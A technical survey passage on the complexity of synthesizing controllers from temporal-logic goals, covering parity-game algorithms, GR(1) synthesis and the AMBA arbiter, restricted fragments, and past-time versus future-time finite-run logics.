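Odd wins from every point. If Even always moves from B to C, the token alternates between priorities 3 and 2, and the highest recurring priority is 3. If Even ever moves from B to A, the token visits priority 4 once and then stays at priority 1 forever. The algorithm nevertheless assigns B and C to Even. It treats the odd priority of B as harmless because Even can move from B to A, where the priority is higher and even. It later discards A because Odd wins from there, but it doesn't go back to reconsider B. (Van der Heijden lets the lowest recurring priority decide, so a priority p in the table corresponds to 4 − p in the original notation.)

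Almost a year later, Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*, still cited only quasipolynomial algorithms for parity games.

The polynomial algorithm came from a more general kind of game. *An Objective Improvement Approach to Solving Discounted Payoff Games* (Dell'Erba, Dumas and Schewe, 2024) describes a chain of known translations. Parity games translate into *mean-payoff games*, in which the players compete over the long-run average of numbers attached to the graph. Mean-payoff games translate into *discounted payoff games*, in which later payoffs count for less, and discounted payoff games translate into *simple stochastic games*, in which chance makes some of the moves. A fast algorithm for simple stochastic games therefore solves the other three kinds as well.

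The first translation replaces each priority p with the payoff (−N)^p, where N is the number of points. If the token ends up in a loop whose highest priority is p, a point with that priority contributes N^p if p is even and −N^p if p is odd. The loop has at most N − 1 other points, and those with the opposite sign contribute at most N^(p−1) each in absolute value, too little to cancel that contribution. So the average payoff around the loop is positive exactly when p is even. In the five-point game, B becomes −125 and C becomes 25, so the loop between them has an average of −50, and Odd wins. For the later translations, a discount rate close enough to zero preserves the winner. A program can treat the discount as a small chance that the game stops at each step.

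Progress on these more general games was fast in late 2026. As of 7 October, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's results in theoretical computer science, listed quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. Soleymani and Farina independently reached a quasipolynomial bound for simple stochastic games by a different method. The values of a game's points solve a system of equations, and their algorithm encloses the solution in a high-dimensional cube, then shortens every side by an eighth each round. At the end of October, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) still described polynomial-time algorithms for turn-based stochastic games as unknown.

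On 28 November, the mathematician Gil Kalai reported a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an optimal strategy in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, where both players see everything and move in turn (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). Parity games can be translated into these games by known methods, so the algorithm also solves parity games in polynomial time, which answers Emerson and Jutla's question.

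### Why faster game solvers leave the bound in place

A polynomial-time solver does not make LTL synthesis tractable, because the game it has to solve is already doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The table compares three running times for a game with N = 2^(2^n) points and k = 2^n priorities, leaving out constants:

| Time to solve the game | In terms of the formula's length n | For n = 10 |
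|---|---|---|
| N^k | 2^(4^n) | 2^1,048,576 |
| N^(log k) | 2^(n × 2^n) | 2^10,240 |
| N^3 | 2^(3 × 2^n) | 2^3,072 |

All three running times are doubly exponential. Emerson and Jutla proved a bound like the first in 1991, and it was already enough to place LTL synthesis in 2EXPTIME. Even an algorithm that visited each point of the game once would need 2^1024 steps. No method can reduce the worst case to exponential time, because the hardness proof applies to every algorithm, including those that never build the game.

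The new solver does help when the goal is already a deterministic parity automaton and the world is an explicit graph. The game is then only about as large as the product of their sizes, so synthesis takes polynomial time. Deterministic parity automata can express every goal that LTL can, so the same goals are tractable when time is measured against the size of the automaton. Synthesis from LTL takes doubly exponential time because LTL can state these goals so briefly. For the ten-bit word example, the LTL formula fits on a page, while a deterministic automaton needs at least 2^1024 states.

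### Between a friendly and a hostile world

Planners are often too pessimistic when they assume an adversary controls every outcome. If a robot sometimes drops what it picks up, no strategy can guarantee success on every run, because the robot might drop the object every time. In *The Planning Spectrum*, Pistore and Vardi (2011) defined AE-LTL, a goal language that combines any LTL formula with a statement of who controls the outcomes and when.

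The statement is a sequence of the letters A and E. During an A turn, a hostile player chooses the outcomes of the plan's actions, and during an E turn, a friendly player does. Each turn lasts for any finite number of actions, possibly none, except that the last turn of a finite sequence never ends. The plan achieves its goal if the friendly player can make the run satisfy the formula whatever the hostile player does. A alone therefore requires every run to satisfy the formula, as in LTL synthesis, while E alone requires at least one run to satisfy it.

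Pistore and Vardi use the example of a robot that stacks three blocks into a tower. Placing a block may knock the tower over, and whenever the robot waits, a bump to the table may do the same. The robot can't guarantee any of the following goals on every run, but they differ in how much hostility a plan can withstand:

- *Build the tower, then take it apart.* A plan that keeps trying succeeds for AEA. The hostile player can delay the tower, but the friendly player then lets the robot finish, and nothing afterwards can undo a goal already met.
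- *Eventually always have the tower standing.* The same approach succeeds for AE but not for AEA. With the last turn, the hostile player simply bumps the table while the robot waits.
- *Always eventually have the tower standing.* Again AE is possible and AEA is not. But a plan that rebuilds the tower whenever it falls also succeeds when A and E turns alternate forever, because the robot can finish the tower during each friendly turn.

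The first goal also shows why a plan may need memory. When one block is on top of another, the robot must add the third if it hasn't completed the tower yet, and remove the top block if it has. The blocks' current positions are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on them isn't enough.

Pistore and Vardi proved that the infinitely many possible sequences of turns have only eight distinct meanings: A, E, AE, EA, AEA, EAE, and the two infinite alternations, one starting with A and the other with E. For example, AEAE means the same as AE. If a plan succeeds for AEAE, it still succeeds when the hostile player skips its second turn, which merges the two friendly turns and leaves AE. Conversely, if a plan succeeds for AE, the friendly player can skip its first turn in AEAE, which merges the two hostile turns and again leaves AE.

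For goals of reaching a state, only three cases remain: the weak (E), strong (A) and strong cyclic (AE) solutions of Cimatti and colleagues. A later hostile turn doesn't affect such a goal, because once the courier has reached the workshop, the stranger can't change that.

Pistore and Vardi's planning algorithm handles the whole language in time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. It represents the goal as an automaton that reads the tree of all possible runs of a plan, then checks whether any plan in the given world produces a tree that the automaton accepts. The automaton has doubly exponentially many states and exponentially many priorities. Pistore and Vardi credit Pnueli and Rosner with the proof that planning for A alone is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm for the full language can have a better worst case. Allowing a plan to count on occasional friendly outcomes makes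 more goals achievable but does not reduce this algorithm's worst-case running time.

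## Restricted goal languages that make synthesis cheaper

Synthesis from LTL takes doubly exponential time because a short formula can require an enormous deterministic automaton. A synthesis tool can avoid this by accepting only goals with small deterministic automata, or by making the user supply the automaton. GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1), which Piterman, Pnueli and Sa’ar (2005) proposed in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, partly does both. Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis*, count GR(1) and synthesis from LTLf as the two major success stories in reactive synthesis.

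### Recurring assumptions and recurring guarantees

A GR(1) specification contains assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must meet. Both can include:

- conditions on the initial state;
- rules about which transitions are allowed, each relating one step to the next;
- recurring conditions of the form *always eventually* p, where p contains no temporal operators.

With m recurring assumptions and n recurring guarantees, the central part of the specification is

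(*always eventually* p1 and … and *always eventually* pm) implies (*always eventually* q1 and … and *always eventually* qn).

The courier's goal has this form. Its one assumption is that the door is open infinitely often, and its two guarantees are that the courier visits each of the two rooms infinitely often. "Never enter the office" also has this form, as a rule about transitions.

An implication also holds when its first half is false, so a system can win by making an assumption fail. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) give an example with two signals in an extended paper also titled *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*. The assumptions are that the environment keeps x on and that x and y agree infinitely often. The system must always set y equal to x and must turn y off infinitely often, which is impossible while x stays on. But if it always sets y to the opposite of x, the signals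 never agree, so the second assumption fails and the implication is true. Bloem and colleagues therefore require the system to obey its own transition rules for as long as the environment obeys its rules. Under this stricter reading the specification is unrealizable, so the designer can see that something is wrong with it. A system can still win by blocking an assumption if it uses only allowed moves.

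### Three nested fixed points

The solving algorithm works on whole sets of states. Its basic operation takes a set S and finds every state from which the system can *force* S, meaning it can make sure the next state is in S whatever the environment does.

The algorithm maintains three sets. Z contains the states from which the system may still be able to win. Y contains the states from which the system is sure to reach a particular guarantee q, unless an assumption fails. X is a set of states that the algorithm is considering adding to Y, using a particular assumption p. A state may stay in X if at least one of these conditions holds:

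1. q holds, and the system can force Z.
2. The system can force Y.
3. p fails, and the system can force X.

The algorithm computes X by starting with every state in Z and repeatedly deleting states that meet none of the conditions, until none are left to delete. From any state that remains, the system either makes progress through condition 1 or 2, or stays forever among states where p fails, which breaks the assumption.

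Y starts empty. In each round, the algorithm computes X for every assumption and combines the results into a larger Y. States that enter Y in later rounds may be further from q, so the system makes progress by always moving to states from earlier rounds.

Z starts with all states. When Y stops growing, it becomes the new Z, and the algorithm moves to the next guarantee. It cycles through the guarantees until a complete pass leaves Z unchanged. Condition 1 is needed because the system must be able to go on to the other guarantees after reaching one.

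Each of the three computations stops at a *fixed point*, a set that another round would not change. X and Z are greatest fixed points, which the algorithm reaches by deleting states, and Y is a least fixed point, which it reaches by adding them.

### A four-state arbiter

Suppose an arbiter lends a resource to two clients, A and B, that always request it. A client may keep the resource for any length of time. The arbiter can also switch permanently to a "solo" mode, in which client A borrows and returns the resource within every step.

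| State | Possible next states | Who chooses | Client served | Resource returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | free, A, B, solo | Arbiter | None | Yes |
| A | A, free | Client A | A | No |
| B | B, free | Client B | B | No |
| solo | solo | Nobody | A | Yes |

The assumption is that the resource is returned infinitely often, and the guarantees are that each client is served infinitely often. The algorithm needs two passes:

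| Pass | Guarantee | Y after round 1 | Y after round 2 | New Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serve A | A, solo | free, A, B, solo | free, A, B, solo |
| 1 | Serve B | B | free, A, B | free, A, B |
| 2 | Serve A | A | free, A, B | free, A, B |
| 2 | Serve B | B | free, A, B | free, A, B |

In the second row, Y first contains only state B. In the next round, "free" enters because the arbiter can hand the resource to client B. State A enters through condition 3, because if client A keeps the resource forever, the assumption fails, and if client A returns it, the arbiter is in "free". The solo state never enters, because the arbiter never serves client B there and the resource keeps being returned. In the second pass, solo no longer counts as a way of serving client A, since the arbiter can't force Z from it.

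The arbiter wins from the three remaining states. Its strategy needs one bit of memory to record which client to serve next, and in "free" it gives the resource to that client.

Without the assumption, the algorithm deletes every state, because a client could keep the resource forever. In his talk *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, Pnueli (2006) reports the same problem in a larger arbiter game, where the specification was unrealizable because nothing obliged a client to release the resource.

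### Polynomial in the number of states

Bloem and colleagues prove that, for m assumptions, n guarantees and N states, the algorithm needs on the order of m × n × N² basic set operations. A direct implementation of the nested loops gives a cubic bound, and the algorithm improves on this by starting each inner computation from an earlier result. Bloem and colleagues also note that Piterman and colleagues' original analysis gave a higher bound than necessary.

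With v true-or-false variables, N is 2^v, so each additional variable multiplies N² by four. Tools store sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compressed form of truth table. This can save a lot of computation, but the diagrams may grow exponentially.

GR(1) synthesis is EXPTIME-complete in the length of the description. The bound above places it in EXPTIME. It is EXPTIME-hard because it includes, as a special case, planning to reach a goal state when actions have unpredictable but visible outcomes. This planning problem can be written in GR(1) by making the world stay at the goal once it gets there and requiring the system to be at the goal infinitely often. GR(1) avoids the exponential that LTL adds, but not the one that comes from describing the world compactly. If the world is fixed and the goal gains more recurring conditions over the same variables, the bound grows only with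 m × n.

### The AMBA bus arbiter

Bloem and colleagues tested the method on an arbiter for the Advanced High-performance Bus, part of the chip designer ARM's AMBA standard. Up to sixteen *masters*, such as processor cores, can share the bus, and the arbiter decides which one may use it. The specification has four assumptions and eleven guarantees. One assumption is that the device at the other end of a transfer is ready infinitely often, since otherwise it would block the bus. One guarantee is that each master infinitely often either owns the bus or isn't requesting it.

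Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. Deciding whether the specification was realizable took only a small part of this time. Most of it went into constructing the strategy, particularly reordering the variables of the decision diagrams to keep the diagrams small.

The generated circuits also grew quickly. For one master, the circuit was about as large as a handwritten one. For ten, it was about a hundred times larger, while the handwritten circuit hardly grew. Both circuits meet the specification, so the extra size is a weakness of the method and isn't required by the goal. The generated arbiter simply serves the masters in turn. *Lazy Synthesis* (2012) reports significantly smaller AMBA arbiters from a method that adds constraints only when a candidate solution violates them.

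The wording of the specification also made a large difference. In *Open Implication*, Greimel, Bloem and colleagues compared an old and a new version on a computer with two gigabytes of memory. Their tool ran out of memory beyond seven masters with the old version but handled fifteen with the new one. They also checked that every system satisfying the new version satisfies the old one.

Such a replacement can be safe even if the two formulas accept different runs. Suppose the old goal is that, if requests keep coming forever, the system never sends two acknowledgements without a request in between. A simpler goal drops the condition that requests keep coming. A run with two acknowledgements in a row and no requests satisfies only the old goal. But after a system sends the extra acknowledgement, requests could still keep coming forever, and that run would violate the old goal too. The same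 systems therefore satisfy both goals, and the simpler one is much easier to synthesize from.

Filippidis, Murray and Holzmann (2016), in *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis*, made further improvements by merging the arbiter's fairness requirements into a single automaton. They also found that reordering the decision diagrams while constructing the strategy prevented the exponential growth seen in earlier work.

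### Goals that GR(1) can't state directly

The goal "every request eventually gets a grant" links two moments, so it isn't a recurring condition on single states. A designer can add a variable, *pending*, that becomes true when a request arrives without a grant and stays true until the grant comes. The goal is then *always eventually not pending*. The extra variable acts as a small deterministic automaton that monitors the run.

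Longer patterns need larger monitors. In the AMBA specification, a guarantee about bursts of four transfers uses a counter with six values, which takes three bits. Each bit can double the number of states and so quadruple the N² bound. Ten *pending* variables could raise the bound by a factor of about a million. For an arbitrary LTL formula, the monitor might need exponentially many bits, which would bring back the second exponential.

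Monitors can't express *eventually always* (robot in depot) because no deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes it, so it can't be one guarantee in a list. A designer can state it indirectly by assuming that the robot is outside the depot infinitely often and making the guarantee *always eventually* false. That guarantee is impossible to meet, so the system wins only if the assumption fails, which means that the robot stays in the depot from some point on. But the designer then can't also require another recurring guarantee, such as sounding a signal infinitely often.

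GR(1) also can't tie different guarantees to different assumptions. Suppose the courier must visit the office infinitely often if the office door keeps opening, and likewise for the workshop. In GR(1), both assumptions go on the same side of one implication, so a permanently shut workshop door would also excuse the courier from visiting the office. Bloem and colleagues list such combinations of implications, called Streett conditions, among the goals that GR(1) can't express. Alur and La Torre recount in *Deterministic Generators and Games for Ltl Fragments* that games with Streett conditions are coNP-complete even if the input lists every state. GR(1) games take polynomial time on the same kind of input.

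### What each operator adds

Alur and La Torre studied which features of LTL make games hard. The input to their games is an explicit graph and a formula, so most of the complexity comes from the goal. They allow "and", "or" and "not" to combine whole formulas freely, but limit what may appear inside each formula:

| Allowed inside each formula | Size of the deterministic automaton | Longest path without repeated states | Complexity of games |
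|---|---|---|---|
| *eventually*, "and" | Exponential | Linear | PSPACE-complete |
| *eventually*, *next*, "and" | Exponential | Exponential | EXPTIME-complete |
| *eventually*, *next*, "and", "or" | Doubly exponential | Exponential | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Full LTL | Doubly exponential | Doubly exponential | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The third column matters because Alur and La Torre found an algorithm for Büchi games that uses memory proportional to the longest path times the logarithm of the graph's size. The goal of visiting n rooms is an example of the first row. Its automaton has 2^n states, but a run can only add to the set of visited rooms, so it changes state at most n times. An algorithm can explore such short paths in polynomial memory.

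Adding the *next* operator removes this advantage. For the goal "visit the office, and have parcel 1 in the workshop exactly twenty steps later", a deterministic automaton has to record which of the last twenty steps visited the office. New visits change this record, and a run can pass through all 2^20 possible records before repeating one.

Solving games for formulas in the first row is PSPACE-complete, even though these formulas can't express "visit every room infinitely often", which needs *eventually* inside *always*. But a game whose only goal is a list of such recurring conditions can be solved in polynomial time.

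### Safety goals can be as hard as full LTL

A *safety* goal, such as "never enter the office", can only be violated at a definite step. Safety LTL is the part of LTL whose formulas use *next*, *always* and *weak until*, with "not" applied only to plain conditions on a state. The formula φ *weak until* ψ holds if φ *until* ψ holds or if φ holds forever. The language can't express delivery or any recurring goal. Its games are simple to solve because the system only has to avoid bad states, but realizability is still 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for full LTL.

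The hardness proof for LTL needs only a few changes to show this. In that proof, the system writes out the computation of an alternating machine with exponential memory, and the environment can challenge any cell. Most of the requirements are already safety goals, because a wrong first configuration or a wrong address appears at a definite step. To check a challenged cell, the formula can use

*not* challenge *weak until* (challenge and the symbol is correct),

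which also holds if no challenge ever comes. The comparison of addresses works the same way.

The only requirement that isn't a safety goal is that the machine eventually accepts. The machine can keep a clock on its tape and reject when time runs out. It has at most doubly exponentially many configurations, so the clock needs only exponentially many digits. The machine then always halts, so the requirement becomes that it never rejects. This gives a safety formula of polynomial length, so the problem is 2EXPTIME-hard, and the general LTL algorithm shows that it is in 2EXPTIME. Exchanging the two players gives the same result for *co-safety* goals, such as delivering a parcel, which any successful run meets at a definite step.

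The difficulty comes from nesting *weak until* inside other operators. Without *weak until*, safety formulas built from *always* and *next* belong to the third row of Alur and La Torre's table, so their games need at most exponential memory.

GXW, a language for controllers of industrial machinery, keeps *weak until* but limits how formulas can use it. Cheng, Hamza and Ruess (2016) define it in *Structural Synthesis for GXW Specifications* as a short list of patterns. The most expressive one requires that whenever an input pattern occurs, an output must stay on, or stay off, until a release condition holds. For example, an automatic door's opening motor must start when someone approaches and run until the door is fully open. The input pattern covers a fixed number of steps, and *weak until* can't be nested.

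Because of these limits, the synthesis tool can build a small component for each requirement and then check whether the components ever require conflicting outputs. Cheng and colleagues show that GXW synthesis is in PSPACE, and in coNP under some further restrictions. Although GXW and safety LTL both exclude recurring goals, their worst-case complexity differs greatly.

Restricting a goal language can never make synthesis harder, because any solver for the larger language also handles the smaller one. But how much easier synthesis becomes doesn't depend on how many goals the restriction excludes. Safety LTL excludes all recurring goals and is still in the same complexity class as LTL, while GR(1) allows many of them and takes polynomial time in the number of states. Deterministic parity automata can express every LTL goal, and the game-solving algorithm that Kalai reported in November 2026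 makes synthesis from them polynomial in the number of automaton states and world states, although the automata may be enormous. The size and structure of the deterministic automaton, relative to the length of the goal, predict the difficulty of synthesis much better than expressiveness does.

### How many real specifications fit

Engineers may rarely need the goals that these languages leave out. Bloem and colleagues report that many hardware designs in Prosyd, a European research project on specifying systems by their properties, fit their approach. They describe specifications without suitable deterministic automata as "not very common", but give no count. In the AMBA study, twelve of the fifteen assumptions and guarantees were already in the required form, and the other three needed monitors. The designers also had to introduce extra signals to keep the specification simple.

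Cheng and colleagues modelled more than seventy control scenarios in GXW, mostly from public training materials for industrial controllers. This is the largest number available, but training exercises are probably simpler than real projects, and the total doesn't show how many scenarios they tried without success. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a specification for a physical robot with sensors, motors and an emergency stop. The paper is useful evidence, but it covers only one small system.

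GR(1) is sometimes too weak. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* looks for assumptions that components can make about each other so that each can meet its goals. In some games, the components' goals depend on each other in a circle, so recurring conditions on states aren't enough. The components then need conditional assumptions, which GR(1) lacks.

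The evidence supports the claim that GR(1) and GXW cover many useful controllers, but it doesn't show that engineers need nothing else. It also partly reflects the effort people put into making specifications fit these languages. Filippidis and colleagues note that automatic translation into deterministic automata may produce harder synthesis problems than properties written by hand, so getting an easier problem often requires a person to do the translation.

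## Goals over finite runs and goals stated about the past

GR(1) and GXW make synthesis cheaper by excluding some goals. Synthesis can also become cheaper when the set of goals stays the same and only the way of writing them changes. The clearest example is a pair of languages for finite runs. LTLf uses the operators of LTL, which look forwards from the first step. Pure-past LTL (PPLTL) evaluates a formula at the last step, and its operators look backwards:

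- *yesterday* φ holds at a step if φ held at the step before, so it is false at the first step;
- φ *since* ψ holds at a step if ψ held then or at some earlier step, and φ has held at every step after that one;
- *once* φ holds at a step if φ held then or at some earlier step;
- *historically* φ holds at a step if φ held then and at every earlier step.

LTLf and PPLTL can express the same goals, namely those that first-order logic can express about finite runs, as Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) recall in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*. Yet synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTLf and EXPTIME-complete for PPLTL. Since the languages are equally expressive, this difference must come from how briefly goals can be written in each.

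### Evaluating a formula as the run unfolds

Suppose the office issues the courier a permit, which lapses if the workshop door is ever closed after the courier leaves. The courier must deliver parcel 1 and still hold a valid permit at the end:

parcel 1 in workshop and (door open *since* robot in office).

To evaluate such a goal, De Giacomo and colleagues store one bit for each subformula that begins with *yesterday* and one for each *since*. The bit for *yesterday* φ records whether φ held one step ago. The bit for φ *since* ψ records whether that whole formula held one step ago. All bits start as false. At each step, the planner works from the smallest subformulas to the largest:

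1. A variable has its current value, and "and", "or" and "not" combine values as usual.
2. *Yesterday* φ is true if its stored bit is true.
3. φ *since* ψ is true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and the stored bit is true.
4. Once every subformula has a value, the planner overwrites the stored bits with the new values, ready for the next step.

The other two operators need no rules of their own, because *once* φ is shorthand for "true *since* φ" and *historically* φ for "not *once* not φ". The permit goal needs a single bit. In this run, the courier first forgets to open the door:

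| Step | Action just taken | Robot in office | Door open | Stored bit | Permit valid now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No | No | False | False |
| 1 | Move to the office | Yes | No | False | True |
| 2 | Move to the depot | No | No | True | False |
| 3 | Open the door | No | Yes | False | False |
| 4 | Move to the office | Yes | Yes | False | True |
| 5 | Move to the depot | No | Yes | True | True |
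| 6 | Pick up parcel 1 | No | Yes | True | True |
| 7 | Move to the workshop | No | Yes | True | True |
| 8 | Put down parcel 1 | No | Yes | True | True |

The permit lapses at step 2 because the courier has left the office and the door is closed. It becomes valid again at step 4, and the goal holds at step 8. The planner never needs to look at more than the current state and one bit, however long the run has been.

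Nested operators work the same way. The goal of having parcel 1 in the workshop exactly three actions after an office visit becomes "parcel 1 in workshop and *yesterday yesterday yesterday* robot in office". Three bits record whether the robot was in the office one, two and three steps ago, and their values shift by one place at each step.

A formula with k subformulas of these two kinds has at most 2^k combinations of stored bits. The current combination and the current state of the world determine the next combination, so the combinations can serve as the states of a deterministic automaton. The automaton's size is at most singly exponential in the length of the formula, and because it is deterministic, it makes no guesses that an adversary could exploit.

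### Why looking forwards costs another exponential

LTLf has similar rules, but they work in the opposite direction, so whether φ *until* ψ holds at a step depends on whether it holds at the next one. A program with a recording of a complete run could evaluate the formula from the last step back to the first, storing one bit per subformula. The courier can't do this because it must choose its actions before the run is complete.

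A deterministic automaton that reads the run forwards has to record how the verdict depends on the future. With m subformulas, there are 2^m possible combinations of truth values at the next step, and the automaton must record whether each one would make the goal true at the first step. This takes a table with 2^m yes-or-no entries, plus one for the case where the run ends here. There are therefore about 2^(2^m) possible tables, which is already in the billions for five subformulas. Many formulas produce only a few of these tables, but doubly exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable, as it is for the goal of answering queries about remembered words.

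De Giacomo and Vardi defined synthesis for LTLf in 2015 and proved it 2EXPTIME-complete. Their algorithm follows the same steps as LTL synthesis, but because the runs are finite, it needs neither Safra's construction nor a parity game. Instead, the system only has to reach an accepting state.

In 2018, De Giacomo and Rubin worked out what this means for planning when outcomes are unpredictable but visible. As De Giacomo and colleagues report, the cost depends on which part of the input grows:

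| Goal language | World grows, goal fixed | Goal grows, world fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a state | EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |
| PPLTL | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| LTLf | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The entries in the middle column are all the same because a fixed goal has a fixed automaton, as with LTL. In a predictable world, planning is PSPACE-complete for both temporal languages.

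### Translating between the two languages

Some short LTLf formulas have no short PPLTL equivalent, so a planner cannot always avoid the second exponential by translating its goals into PPLTL. The remembered-words goal is an example. For n-bit words, its LTLf formula grows in proportion to n, but its deterministic automaton needs at least 2^(2^n) states. A PPLTL formula of length s has a deterministic automaton of size exponential in s, so any PPLTL formula for this goal must have a length at least on the order of 2^n.

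Translating from PPLTL to LTLf can lengthen a formula just as much. Reversing a run turns *next* into *yesterday* and *until* into *since*, so swapping these operators turns any LTLf formula for a goal into a PPLTL formula of the same length for the reversed goal. The reversed remembered-words goal therefore has a short PPLTL formula but no short LTLf formula.

Aminof and colleagues likewise give an exponential lower bound for translation in both directions. The best algorithms De Giacomo and colleagues knew of take triply exponential time, and they knew of no matching lower bound. Even the exponential lower bound makes automatic translation a poor way to save time, so the saving is available only to someone who can state the goal briefly in PPLTL to begin with.

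For many common goals this is easy. "After any office visit, return to the depot" seems to be about the future, but at the end of a run it means that no office visit is still waiting for a return:

not ((not robot in depot) *since* (robot in office and not robot in depot)).

De Giacomo and colleagues list short PPLTL versions of several PDDL3 constraints and of fourteen templates from DECLARE, a language for describing business processes. They recommend PPLTL for goals that people naturally describe in terms of the past, such as having always paid the fare before boarding a bus. Their lists suggest that many everyday goals are short in both languages, but don't show how often an engineer would need a goal that is long in at least one of them.

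### The 2016 claim that LTLf synthesis is EXPTIME-complete

Baier and colleagues contradicted De Giacomo and Vardi in a 2016 research note, *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete*. The note uses De Giacomo and Vardi's definition of the problem and presents its result as a correction. The time hierarchy theorem implies that EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME differ, so at most one of the two results can be right.

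The claim had some appeal because, as Baier and colleagues pointed out, LTLf synthesis would follow the same pattern as planning to reach a state, which is EXPTIME-complete when the planner can observe the full state and 2EXPTIME-complete when it can't. Their algorithm keeps a set of formulas still to be satisfied. At each step it considers every possible input, then guesses an output and which side of each "or" to pursue. This fits in the polynomial memory of an alternating machine, which would put the problem in EXPTIME.

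The trouble lies in the guess about "or". Let the stranger control the door, and let the goal be

(*next* door open) or (*next* door closed).

The courier achieves this by letting the run last for two steps, since the door must be in one position or the other. But the algorithm must pick a half at the first step, before it accounts for the stranger's move at the second. Whichever half it picks, one of the stranger's moves makes that half false, so the algorithm wrongly reports that the courier has no strategy. The same error occurs when a game is played on a nondeterministic automaton and the system must commit to the automaton's guesses.

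The note's correctness proof works in only one direction, showing that a strategy exists when the algorithm answers yes. For the converse, the proof assumes that a single series of guesses can serve every continuation of a run, and the door goal is a counterexample to that assumption. The note also proves that the problem is EXPTIME-hard, which is true but weaker than the known 2EXPTIME-hardness. Later work by De Giacomo and colleagues and by Aminof and colleagues keeps the 2EXPTIME result, and the note gives no reason to doubt it.

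### Turning past goals into ordinary planning tasks

The update rules also give a simple way to plan for PPLTL goals with existing planners. De Giacomo and colleagues built a tool called Plan4Past that rewrites the planning task as follows:

- It adds one variable for each stored bit, initially false.
- It adds a rule for each subformula that computes the subformula's current value from the state and the stored bits. (Planners call such computed values derived predicates.)
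- It gives every action the same extra effects, which update the stored bits.
- It makes the new goal that the whole formula is currently true.

The translation adds at most as many variables as the goal has subformulas. It adds no actions, so any plan for the new task also solves the original one unchanged. Unlike Torres and Baier's translation of LTLf goals, it does not require the planner to resolve automaton choices, so it also works without modification when actions have unpredictable outcomes. A planner for the new task can return a rule that depends only on the current state, because the new variables store whatever memory the original goal requires.

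De Giacomo and colleagues first measured how much running time the translation adds when it isn't needed. They took competition problems whose goals only concern the final state, restated each goal as "*once* (goal)", and compared running times with and without the translation. The tests covered 102 block-stacking problems and 150 elevator problems with predictable actions, and 30 block-stacking and 40 driving problems with unpredictable ones. The overhead was small in all four sets, and on the predictable block-stacking problems it didn't grow as the problems got harder.

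They then lengthened the goals, both in the elevator test where LTLFOND2FOND got stuck and in a series that required stacking as many as twenty blocks in a fixed order. Plan4Past scaled much further than both competing tools on these two series. For twenty elevator passengers it stores twenty bits, while a deterministic automaton needs about a million states. FOND4LTLf, the other competitor, received the same PPLTL formulas but wrote out the automaton state by state, so its slower times come from how it represents the automaton, not from the goal language.

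Results were less one-sided when actions had unpredictable outcomes. On block-stacking, Plan4Past was competitive with FOND4LTLf and sometimes better. On the driving problems, where a vehicle may get a flat tyre and has to visit places in order, every tool solved only a few instances. De Giacomo and colleagues had to write their own goals and chose ones with short formulas in both LTLf and PPLTL, so the goals favour neither language. The experiments are good evidence that PPLTL goals add little to the work of an ordinary planner, but they did not test goals that are short in LTLf and long in PPLTL.

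### From finite runs to infinite ones

A courier that works indefinitely needs goals about infinite runs, which neither language can state. Aminof and colleagues extend both by applying a finite-run formula to the *prefixes* of an infinite run, meaning its finite beginnings. The resulting languages, LTLf+ and PPLTL+, offer four ways to do this:

| Which prefixes satisfy φ | Kind of goal | Example for the courier |
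|---|---|---|
| At least one | Guarantee | Deliver parcel 1 |
| All of them | Safety | Never enter the office |
| Infinitely many | Recurrence | Keep coming back to the depot |
| All but finitely many | Persistence | From some point on, stay in the depot |

Formulas can combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not", but can't nest one inside another. The four kinds come from Manna and Pnueli's classification of temporal goals. Manna and Pnueli showed that combinations of the four kinds cover everything LTL can express, so LTLf+, PPLTL+ and LTL can state the same goals.

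In this form, the goal of eventually staying in the depot avoids the difficulty it posed for deterministic Büchi automata. The two-state automaton for the return goal, with states *home* and *away*, also works here if the test changes from visiting *home* infinitely often to visiting *away* only finitely often. A synthesis tool builds one such automaton per finite-run formula, runs them side by side, and never has to make an automaton for infinite runs deterministic.

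The remaining game has an *Emerson-Lei condition*, which can be any combination, with "and", "or" and "not", of statements that the play visits certain states infinitely often. Hausmann and colleagues cite a time bound of roughly k! × N^(k+2) for solving a game with N points and k such statements. For a PPLTL+ formula of length n, N is about 2^n and k is at most n, so the bound is about n! × 2^(n(n+2)), which is still a single exponential of a polynomial. For LTLf+, N can be 2^(2^n), so the time is doubly exponential.

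Synthesis is therefore EXPTIME-complete for PPLTL+ and 2EXPTIME-complete for LTLf+. Aminof and colleagues note that earlier attempts at exponential-time synthesis had to exclude part of LTL. PPLTL+ can express every LTL goal, but some goals require longer formulas. No polynomial-time algorithm can translate every LTL formula into PPLTL+, because LTL synthesis would then be in EXPTIME, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

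The ranking changes if the question is only whether some run satisfies a formula, with no opponent. This problem is PSPACE-complete for LTL and PPLTL+ but EXPSPACE-complete for LTLf+, even though LTLf+ is no harder than LTL for synthesis. The difference comes from formulas that require all prefixes to satisfy φ. Because each prefix ends at a different step, a nondeterministic automaton may need a different series of guesses for each one. Tracking a deterministic automaton instead can take exponential memory. In PPLTL+, the stored bits determine at each step whether the prefix ending there satisfies φ.

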